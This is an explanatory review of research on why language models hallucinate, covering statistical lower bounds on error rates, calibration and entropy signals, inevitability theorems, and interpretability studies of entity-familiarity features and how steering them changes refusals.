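Much of that gap came from a bias towards naming the user as the source. Without feedback, the models were right about 76% of the words the user had supplied but only 38% of their own. On a measure that corrects for this bias, most models scored close to chance, with Llama 3.3 70B a clear exception. Telling the models after each reply whether they were right nearly closed the gap, but it had odd side effects. With the shorter list, Llama 3.3 70B became better at identifying sources, yet it tended to state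 higher confidence when it was wrong than when it was right (AUROC 0.34). Gemma 3 12B, one of the smaller models, began to systematically confuse its own words with the user's.

These experiments are about who supplied a word, not whether a claim was recalled or guessed. Who supplied a word is in one way the easier question, because the conversation shows who wrote what. All six models were open models run at temperature zero, and pairs of related words are very different from factual claims. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a model's account of where something earlier in a long conversation came from.

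### The two-worlds argument

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (March 2026), Mason and Anand argue that the problem is one of principle. Their example is the same question asked in two worlds: "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model should give the study's conclusion in the world where the study exists and abstain in the world where it doesn't.

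Write $\pi(r \mid q)$ for the probability that a model gives response $r$ to question $q$. Mason and Anand call a model honest, with a margin of error $\varepsilon$, if it gives the correct answer with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ when there is one, and abstains with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ when there isn't. If the response depends only on the question, honesty in both worlds requires

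$$\pi(\text{correct answer} \mid q) + \pi(\text{abstain} \mid q) \ge 2(1-\varepsilon).$$

For any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, the right-hand side is greater than 1, but the probabilities of two mutually exclusive responses cannot add up to more than 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for instance, the model would have to answer at least 90% of the time and abstain at least 90% of the time.

The proof is valid, but it assumes that the same model exists in both worlds. A real model's parameters come from text about the world it was trained in. If Yamamoto's study existed and the training text discussed it, the model in world A would have different parameters from the model in world B, and the two could respond differently to the same question. The theorem applies only when training would produce the same model in both worlds, for example if the study came out after the training data ended, or if no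 document in the data mentioned it. Even then, a web search can distinguish the two worlds, and Mason and Anand accept that a model with retrieved documents could in principle behave differently in each.

Where the theorem does apply, its definition of honesty is demanding. A model that has never come across the study and says "I don't know" counts as dishonest in world A because an answer exists, though most people would call that reply honest. The theorem establishes that a model can't reliably report facts for which it has no evidence.

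Text can sometimes indicate how well supported a claim is. Suppose that half of the studies users ask about are real and half are invented. If a model gives a definite answer 90% of the time in both cases, a definite answer leaves the chance that the study is real at 50%. If it gives one 90% of the time for real studies and 10% of the time for invented ones, a definite answer raises that chance to 90%. How much a reader can learn from an answer depends on how often the model abstains when it should, and models differ widely in this.

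According to Mason and Anand's second theorem, a supervisor who lacks the resources to check an answer has to give it the same reward in both worlds, so that reward can't teach the model to answer in one and abstain in the other. This is correct for a single answer that nobody can check. But training also includes many answers that people can check, and a model might apply what it learns from those to Dr. Yamamoto. The paper formally proves only that the training signal is identical, and argues informally that identical behaviour follows.

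### Stated confidence, text cues and entropy

Mason and Anand also measured what a reader could use in practice. They tested four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo-3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B. Half of the 200 questions in their main set had known answers. The other half had none, and included questions about invented people, fictional diseases and future events.

| Signal | AUROC |
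|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.28–0.36 |
| Length of the reply | 0.63 |
| Several text cues combined | at most 0.70 |
| Token entropy | 0.757 |

The models' stated confidence was worse than useless if taken at face value. It was moderate for facts they got right and highest for plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. (Why wording and stated confidence come apart from a model's internal doubt is the subject of a later section.)

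An AUROC well below 0.5 is still informative. A reader who knew about the reversal, and trusted these models more when they claimed less confidence, would get an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72. That is about as good as the combined text cues and not far below entropy. These measurements suggest that text carries a usable signal, but that it is weak and can point the wrong way.

Entropy's practical advantage over length was also modest. Suppose someone can check only 30% of the replies and replaces any fabrications they find with an abstention. Choosing which replies to check by entropy raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2%, compared with 87.6% when choosing by length alone.

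The entropy score of 0.757 measures how well entropy separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so a model that properly declines a question about an invented disease is grouped with one that makes up the symptoms. The paper is also inconsistent, describing fabrications as having lower entropy than facts in one place and showing them with higher entropy in another.

Mason and Anand report that invented references had lower entropy than real ones. A model can fluently produce a reference like "Smith et al., 2024", but a real reference requires specific details that the model may have only partly memorized. A reader who took low entropy as a sign of truth would therefore trust invented references more than real ones. Many users couldn't measure entropy anyway, because providers of the most capable models typically supply only the text.

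Mason and Anand repeated the entropy test on five more models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, and got AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.88. They didn't repeat the stated-confidence experiment on these models, so the evidence for the reversal comes from four small models. The reversal may not hold for larger commercial models such as Claude 5 Sonnet, whose stated confidence was comparatively well calibrated in the test by Şenol and colleagues.

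## Why does learning from true text still produce false statements?

Even a model trained only on true sentences would write some false ones. A finite body of text leaves out most facts, and the pretraining loss rewards a model for producing the kinds of sentences people write. When people write about someone's birthday, they usually give a date. A model that imitates them gives dates too, including for people whose birthdays it has never encountered.

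*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) turned this intuition into a minimum error rate. One of its examples is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But a program that uses such predictions to write whole sentences of this kind will nearly always write falsehoods, because far more lunches can be described than were actually eaten. Kalai and colleagues later found a more general proof that also covers questions and abstentions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a revised version of that proof.

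### Writing true statements and recognizing them

The proof links writing statements to an easier task, Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels a given statement as valid or as an error. Spelling errors like "Greatings. How kan eye help?" are easy to classify because they break patterns found throughout English text, but a wrong birthday is hard to catch because nothing about the sentence "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" marks it as false. According to the proof, a model that does badly at Is-It-Valid must also write many errors, unless its output differs from the training text in a particular way.

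Every plausible string belongs either to a set $V$ of valid strings or to a set $E$ of errors. The training text contains no errors. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of string $x$ in that text, and $\hat p(x)$ the probability that the model writes $x$. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to strings in $E$.

The Is-It-Valid test consists half of valid strings, drawn in proportion to $p$, and half of errors, drawn evenly from $E$. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every string a probability. The rule is to label a string valid if $\hat p(x)$ is above $1/|E|$ and an error otherwise. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of the test that this rule gets wrong. When the model answers prompts, each prompt $c$ has its own valid responses $V_c$ and errors $E_c$, the threshold becomes $1/\min_c |E_c|$, and the result is

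$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \delta .$$

In the case without prompts, the rule mistakenly accepts an error when the model gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$. The same error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so the model writes it more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

The rule can also go wrong by rejecting valid strings. Suppose 30% of the training text consists of valid strings that the model assigns probabilities below the threshold. If the model's output matches the text in this respect, 30% of what it writes will also fall below the threshold. Valid strings can't account for much of that 30%, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so nearly all of it must be errors. The term $|V|/|E|$ allows for the valid strings, and $\delta$ allows for any mismatch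 between the model's output and the text.

When a model is asked for a person's birthday that it has never seen, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The table compares a model that guesses, a model that abstains and, for contrast, a model that has learned the date. It assumes that the text always gives a date when it discusses birthdays.

| Model's response | Error rate | Is-It-Valid mistakes | δ | Lower bound on error rate | Average loss |
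|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 365 dates equally likely | 99.7% | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 5.9 |
| 99% "I don't know", 1% spread over all dates | 1.0% | 50% | 0.99 | 0.5% | 10.5 |
| 99% the right date, 1% spread over the others | 1.0% | 0% | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |

Without the fact, a model can't reach the last row. It can guess or abstain, and the pretraining loss is much lower for guessing.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model's prediction of it is never checked during training. But the model is trained to predict many other people's birthdays the first time they appear, before it has seen the dates. Those texts give a date, so the model learns to supply one even when it doesn't know the right one, and it does the same for the missing birthday.

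### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Let $T$ be the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. Then $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, the difference between the share of the model's output that falls in $T$ and the share of the training text that does. In the second row of the table, 99% of the output is a sentence in $T$ that never appears in the training text, so $\delta$ is 0.99.

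Kalai and colleagues give a short argument for why training tends to remove such a gap. Multiply the probability of every string in $T$ by a number $s$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. Apart from a constant, the average loss becomes

$$L(s) = -\,p(T)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1-\hat p(T)+s\,\hat p(T)\bigr).$$

At $s=1$, which changes nothing, the slope of this curve is $\hat p(T)-p(T)$, and its absolute value is $\delta$. If $\delta$ is above zero, a small change to $s$ in one direction lowers the loss. So $\delta$ should be small if the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment and training has reached a point where no small change lowers the loss.

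Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half of the texts about obscure people say the person's birthday is unknown. A model that matches the text will abstain about half the time and guess a date the other half. The writers were reporting gaps in their own knowledge or in the records, and those gaps have no particular connection to what the model has learned.

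The evidence that real base models have a small $\delta$ is mostly indirect. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala point out that choosing among four listed answers is different from generating text freely, which their theorem is about. An auditor could estimate $\delta$ directly by comparing the share of training samples with probabilities above the threshold to the share of generated samples above it.

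The guessing model in the table gives each date a probability of about 0.3%, so its intrinsic uncertainty is close to the maximum, even though each answer names a single date. The pretraining argument therefore explains confident-sounding false statements that would probably change if someone asked again, but not why a model would give the same wrong date every time.

### Facts that appear only once

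A base model must guess more often when more facts are missing from its training text. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate what share of facts is missing, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the Good-Turing estimate is that the next butterfly has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet in the net. If the naturalist sets aside one of the 100 at random, its species is absent from the other 99 only if it was one of the 20, which has a probability of 20%. The next butterfly is in almost the same position relative to the first 100.

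For a language model, the butterflies are training examples and the species are questions. Kalai and colleagues call a question a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, $N$. It estimates the chance that the next example will answer a question the training text hasn't answered.

For those unseen questions the classifier can do no better than chance. The proof assumes that right answers are random and unrelated to each other, so nothing the model has read bears on an unseen one. Training would have gone the same way if the world had drawn those answers after it ended. On average, a classifier that is already fixed then gets half of the unseen part of the test wrong. The factor of 2 in the bound cancels that half, which leaves the singleton rate itself, less some corrections. With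 a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta .$$

If each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, the singleton rate is 0.20 and there are 100 million training examples, then the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. The error rate is therefore at least about 0.18 minus $\delta$. With only 10,000 examples, the third term grows to about 0.90, which makes the lower bound negative and therefore uninformative.

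Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model can come close to this minimum. They construct a model with $\delta=0$ that memorizes every answer it has seen, abstains as often as the text does and otherwise picks a date at random. In the case with 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 0.201.

All of this constructed model's errors concern people whose birthdays never appeared in the training text. It makes none about the singletons, which only indicate how many of those unseen people there are. The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. If ten training examples mention Einstein's birthday eight times and two obscure birthdays once each, the rate is 20%, although two of the three people are singletons. The bound applies when questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training text. The model would make fewer errors if users asked mostly about famous people,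 and more if they asked mostly about obscure ones.

The 20% figure is an illustration, not a measurement of a real training set. The theorem also assumes that answers follow no pattern, but most facts follow at least some pattern. Kalai and Vempala leave out people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day, because a model could learn the habit and predict a lunch it had never read about. In the invented biography of Ilse Vannerholt, her reason for leaving research is close to arbitrary, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to get her age wrong.

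### A test with controlled training data

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) checked the relationship by building training sets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They call a fact that appears once a monofact.

The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records and then generated another 10,000. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose in roughly a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. That share could stay below the monofact rate because the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the rate, and miscalibration also rose.

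This result may have a second explanation. After a bigram model writes "Drama", it no longer has access to the film's name, so it may add the year of a different drama. Such errors come from the model's design and would occur even if it had seen every true record. Training sets with few monofacts also tend to contain fewer distinct records for the model to mix up, which might produce the same pattern. Miao and Kearns found that models that look further back produce fewer false records, but the relationship with monofacts remains.

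They then trained four small transformer models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies with details such as a birth date, a home town and an employer. Again, models trained on data with fewer monofacts made fewer false statements, and they learned faster.

Experiments tested the effect of miscalibration by keeping the monofact rate fixed and repeating a small part of the training data. The smaller T5 model trained normally for two-thirds of the run, then a randomly chosen 5% of the biographies counted ten times for the rest. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. On the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8% to 10%. Repeating examples at both stages didn't help any of the models. GPT-2 is closer than T5 to the design of current assistants, so the 40% reduction is probably a poor guide to the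 method's effect on them.

A user who asks about a particular person might not benefit. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination by letting the models write biographies freely, and a model that has seen some biographies many times will write more of those and fewer uncertain ones. They also gave the models prompts such as a person's name followed by "birthday is". In the T5 run with the 40% drop, the error rate on these prompts ended up about where it had been before the repetition began, while ordinary training without repetition kept slowly lowering it. The repetition mostly changed what the model wrote about, and Miao and Kearns warn that it could make a model bring up the repeated facts too often.

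Miao and Kearns's study supports the direction of both effects, since hallucination rose with monofacts and, in some configurations, fell as miscalibration rose. Kalai and colleagues describe the study as largely corroborating their theory, but it doesn't confirm the exact formula. When Miao and Kearns tried to fit precise coefficients, the values varied widely with the model and the data, so they studied only the general relationship.

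### Errors that missing facts don't explain

The singleton argument doesn't account for invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. The title of a published article usually appears in many places, including the author's web page, library indexes and the reference lists of other articles. Few titles should therefore be singletons, and the minimum error rate for them should be low. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need for models to invent references, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. A database built from the same text would return the titles reliably. (Why a network can fail to produce a fact it has stored is the subject of a later section.)

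Some models can't represent the pattern they need, however much text they are trained on. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "She lost it and was completely out of", which should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of", which should end with "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of", so it must give the next word the same probabilities in both sentences. If it writes "her" 70% of the time and "his" 30%, it is wrong in 30% of the sentences about women and 70% of those about men. When both sentences are equally common, its average error rate is 50%, however it divides the probability between "her" and "his".

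The general version of this result applies when every prompt has exactly one valid response, so that abstaining isn't an option. Write $\text{opt}$ for the lowest Is-It-Valid error rate that any model of the given type can reach, and $C$ for the smallest number of choices a prompt offers. Then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}.$$

The trigram model has $C=2$ and $\text{opt}=1/2$, so the formula gives 1/2. The formula doesn't contain $\delta$, so changing the model's calibration can't remove the errors.

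In a more recent case, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times in 2025 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 each time, though the correct answer is 1. Other assistants gave answers as high as 7. DeepSeek-V3 reads the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so it doesn't receive most of the letters separately. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. If the two models had similar training text, as the researchers assume, a lack of data can't explain the mistake.

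Unfamiliar prompts cause errors too. The question of whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead may be rare in training text, so a model may respond as it would to the more usual comparison of feathers with lead. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt to continue a sentence naming "the 15 Elves of San Salami". No true continuation exists, and writers who begin a sentence like that seldom finish it by saying they don't know.

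Real training text also contains falsehoods, which the proofs deliberately leave out. Base models can learn common misconceptions and conspiracy theories from this text and repeat them, though post-training removes some of these. Finally, some questions have definite answers that no practical program can find, such as what a securely encrypted message contains. A model that answers such questions will nearly always be wrong, even if its training text contains no errors.

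### Theorems about inevitability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove a result that sounds much stronger. They treat a language model as any program that always returns an answer. They treat the truth as a function $f$ that a program could compute and that gives exactly one correct output for every input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from that of $f$ on at least one input.

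Xu and colleagues' proof uses a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and number all the questions. They then define the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. To make each model wrong about infinitely many questions, they make the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all models up to that number. The correct answer to question 5, for example, differs from the answers of models 0 to 5.

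The argument holds for any architecture, any amount of training data and any prompting technique. But it defines the truth by reference to the models, specifically so that they fail. It shows that no model can be right in every possible world, without identifying any question about the actual world that a model must get wrong.

Errors on infinitely many questions can also be very rare. Suppose users ask question 0 half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth of the time, and so on. The proof guarantees that model 20 is wrong about question 20 and every later one, but together those make up less than one in a million of the questions asked. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) disputes the practical importance of such theorems because the errors can be so infrequent. It notes that another inevitability proof, based on the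 halting problem (no program can always tell whether another program will finish), is also a diagonal argument.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves that generating valid strings is easier than identifying the language they come from. In its setting, a language is any infinite set of valid strings. An opponent picks one language from a known list, which may itself be infinite, and reveals its strings one by one. After each, the program must produce a new string from the same language. Some program can always do this without error after a finite number of steps, whereas earlier work by Gold and Angluin had shown that identifying the opponent's language is often impossible.

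*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the method. The program keeps a sequence of languages that fit everything revealed so far, each contained in the one before, and generates from one of the later, smaller languages. Suppose the candidates are all whole numbers, the even numbers and the multiples of 4, and the opponent has chosen the even numbers. After seeing 8, 4 and 12, the program generates multiples of 4, which are all valid because they are even. If 6 appears, it rules out the multiples of 4 and generates even numbers instead. In general, the true language eventually joins the sequence permanently, and every language after it is a subset of it, so the output is valid.

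The program's output is less varied as a result. Until 6 appears, it never produces 2, 6 or 10, although all of them are valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a program has to give up breadth to avoid errors. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that for a large family of language models it does. Kalai and colleagues summarize this research as showing that a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output, a failure called mode collapse. The T5 model that Miao and Kearns trained on repeated biographies seems to have moved toward mode collapse, since it produced fewer false biographies and a few familiar ones made up more of its output.

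These results are compatible because Xu and colleagues require the one correct answer to every question, while Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept any valid new string and set no limit on how long the program takes to become reliable. Neither result covers how often a model will make mistakes. The bound based on singletons does, but it applies only to a model whose output resembles its training text.

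Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a system that answers from a database of questions and answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never states a falsehood as long as its database is correct. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" would still be a hallucination whenever the question has another answer, but that is far from the usual meaning of the word. The system answers too few questions to be a useful assistant, but it shows that a system can avoid false statements, and that the minimum error rate applies to base models that match their training text.

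The system escapes the bound because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than people write it in ordinary text, which makes its $\delta$ large. Its confidence can still be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, since it could state 100% confidence in every answer it gives and be right each time. Post-training could in principle also move a base model towards abstaining when it lacks a fact, without making its stated confidence less accurate. Whether it does depends on what developers reward, and most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

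## What happens inside a model when it answers a question it cannot answer?

When an assistant gets a question it can't answer, part of its internal activity pushes towards a plausible answer and part towards declining. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the outcome depends partly on whether the model recognizes the name in the question. But a model can recognize a name without having stored the fact the user wants, and it may then give a false answer.

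A model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. A feature is a direction in these numbers, roughly a pattern across many of them, that researchers can link to a concept such as basketball. In what they call steering, they strengthen or suppress the feature while the model runs and see whether the answer changes.

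### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball". The model has no information about Batkin, so it guesses, as pretraining taught it to. But if a user asks the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologizes and says it can't find a sports figure with that name.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the mechanism behind the apology. The model declines by default because a group of "can't answer" features is active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this activity, and they too seem to be on until something suppresses them. Sport-related features push the model to name a sport, but for the unfamiliar name Batkin, the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

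The name "Michael Jordan" activates features specific to the basketball player. These activate more general features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

The researchers tested this explanation by steering the known-answer features on four questions.

| Question | Usual reply | Change to known-answer features | New reply |
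|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Declines | Strengthened | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | "Basketball" | Suppressed | Sometimes a word of doubt, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthened | A made-up answer |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper he didn't write | Strongly suppressed | Declines |

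None of the known-answer features were active for the name of Batson, a researcher at Anthropic. As the researchers strengthened these features, the "can't answer" features weakened, until the model made something up.

### When a familiar name passes for a known answer

The model gave a false answer about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, without being steered. It credited him with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field by other people. Some of the features that had been active for Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they partly suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers removed this suppression, the model eventually declined to answer.

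The known-answer features affect whether the model answers, but they don't supply the answer. Once the model has started to answer, it still has to produce a title, and a famous paper on deep learning is a reasonable guess for a deep learning researcher. This explanation is an extrapolation, and it also suggests a cause of some invented references that the theory of missing facts doesn't explain. For example, a model might recognize the name of the invented botanist Ilse Vannerholt from one short entry, then answer a question about the end of her career, which the entry doesn't mention.

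The evidence for this mechanism has several gaps. The researchers had to push the features far beyond their normal range to get interesting effects. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to interpret the results for each prompt. The four questions are therefore case studies and don't establish how often a familiar name causes a false answer.

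It is also unclear how much the model's features reflect the information the model has stored. They might represent only a prediction, based on how familiar a name is, that the model can answer.

The same model can say "I don't know" for reasons unrelated to what it knows. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a researcher told Claude 3.5 Haiku to play a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know. Without the instruction, it correctly answered 3√3. Features for speaking as a child strengthened the "I don't know" response.

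A feature for hard problems contributed to the same response. It was also active when the model played a graduate student and answered correctly, so it wasn't enough on its own to make the model decline. It was inactive when the "preschooler" answered the square root of 25, but strengthening it there made declining more likely. Anthropic asks readers to treat this result as preliminary.

### Known and unknown entities in Gemma 2

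Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied a larger set of names in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They had the models complete sentences about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels are imperfect, since a model can guess a fact correctly or fail to produce one that it has stored.

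The researchers looked for features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's list of numbers as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each feature they measured how often it was active on the last token of a name, and calculated

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}},$$

where $f$ is the share of names in each group that activate it. A feature that is active for 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones, for instance, scores 0.75. They used the reverse difference to find features for unknown names.

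The best features worked for all four types of entity. One was active for *12 Angry Men*. Another, the unknown-entity feature, was active for the nonexistent "20 Angry Men" and for "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of Michael Jordan. In the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, scores rose to a peak around layer 9 and then levelled off.

Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B. The unmodified model declined some of them. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it decline almost all of them, and it also declined to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it made the model invent a birth date for a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects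 were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers had found these features with a dictionary trained on the base model, but they also affected the assistant. This suggests that the model develops a signal for familiar names in pretraining and learns in post-training to use it when declining questions.

The features also affect how a model retrieves facts. Early in the network, parts called attention heads gather the tokens of a name into its last token. Later heads read facts about the entity from that token and copy them to the position where the model writes its answer. These later heads give less weight to unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced that weight even for a known entity, and strengthening the known-entity feature increased it. The same signal may therefore help the model both decline questions and retrieve answers.

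Familiarity with a name and doubt about a particular answer seem to involve different features. In an older assistant, Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues looked only at questions the model had answered, and searched for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best one separated them with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text it was active on passages about missing information, such as a shooting "for reasons unknown". (Whether more general tests can separate a model's true statements from its false ones is a later subject.)

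### Steering a feature and relying on it

The steering in these Gemma experiments was strong. The added vector had about twice the magnitude of the model's entire activation vector at that point, so it could cause refusals through pathways the model doesn't normally use.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the same features in Gemma 2 2B. Steering at the weakest published strength raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the unknown-entity feature to a high value within its normal range, on the last token of the name only, abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Pushing the feature beyond its normal range at that token raised abstention by 12 points.

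They also matched 148 questions about unknown entities with 148 about known ones. The model abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown entities. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from each "unknown" question into its "known" partner reproduced only 12% of that gap, or about 3 points, and copying in the other direction removed 7% of it. For the known-entity feature, the figures were 5% and 20%. None of these four effects was clearly different from zero.

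In a further experiment, Che and Li used two names for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used the common name. Copying the model's full list of numbers from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none.

The information that distinguishes a familiar name is therefore present at that point in the network, but most of it lies outside this feature. A broader direction, calculated from the average difference between known and unknown names, had larger effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying it into questions about known entities reproduced 89% of the gap in abstention, but removing it from questions about unknown entities eliminated only 7%. Removal could have little effect if other parts of the model carry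 the same information. In Gemma, copying the direction reproduced 27% of the gap and removing it eliminated 61%.

Editing a direction at one token can also make its effect across the whole network look smaller than it is. Che and Li found this with a different direction, which makes a model refuse instructions. Erasing it at one layer and token lowered refusals by 5 points, while erasing it everywhere lowered them by 45. This may be why removing the unknown-entity direction from all of Gemma's weights had such a large effect. The audit weakens the case that either published feature is the main control on refusal, though it doesn't show that recognition is irrelevant. Nobody has run the same tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers steered groups of features but also had to push them unusually hard.

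*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap in Gemma 2 2B between detecting questions about invented things and getting the model to decline them. A classifier reading the model's internal activity perfectly separated 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from 50 about real ones. Some of the names sound invented, which could have helped the classifier, but the model's activity also separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly. Yet when the researchers shifted the model's activity along the average difference between the invented and real groups, the model declined less often and made up more answers. Shifting it along a direction based on cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" lowered the rate of made-up answers from about 70% to 40%.

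### Newer models and other languages

Steering works much better in at least one newer model. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked Gemma-4-12B in Polish about 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes, and derived a direction for familiarity from the difference between the model's activations for the well-known athletes and for the other two groups. Steering the model towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering it towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model fluently made up biographies instead.

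Random pushes of the same size produced garbled text instead of refusals, so the effect depended on the direction. But the push acted at every token, including those the model wrote, and the test used the same athletes from which the direction was derived. Like the original Gemma experiments, the test shows that the direction can control refusal, but not how the model uses it in ordinary conversation.

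Brzezinka also tested whether the recognition signal depends on the language of the question. Classifiers trained on the activity of Gemma-4 and Bielik, a family of Polish models, during Polish questions still worked when the questions were in English. The names stayed the same, so the test covered only changes in the surrounding wording, not full translation. For athletes, cities and artists absent from the classifiers' training data, the Bielik classifiers kept at least 98% of their original AUROC and the Gemma-4 classifiers kept between 74% and 93%.

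Some models never decline to answer, even though their internal activity distinguishes real names from invented ones. Bielik-11B, the Polish-adapted PLLuM-12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B each gave 1,600 answers about people and cities, a quarter of them invented, without a single refusal. Classifiers using these models' internal activity separated real from invented names with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with at most 0.79 using only the spelling of the names. Gemma-4-12B declined in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people but only 3% of those about cities. Its refusals seem to reflect caution about biographies as well as missing knowledge.

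Recognizing that something exists is also easier than knowing facts about it, and the Karpathy error fits this pattern. The classifier for Bielik-11B separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but its scores were worse at separating the real names the model answered correctly from those it got wrong (0.76). For PLLuM-12B the figures were 0.90 and 0.72.

Larger models that write out their reasoning have similar features. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found one in the middle layers of Qwen3.6-27B that separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81. Che and Li report that steering that feature alone didn't improve the model's calibration, and that removing several features increased hallucination.

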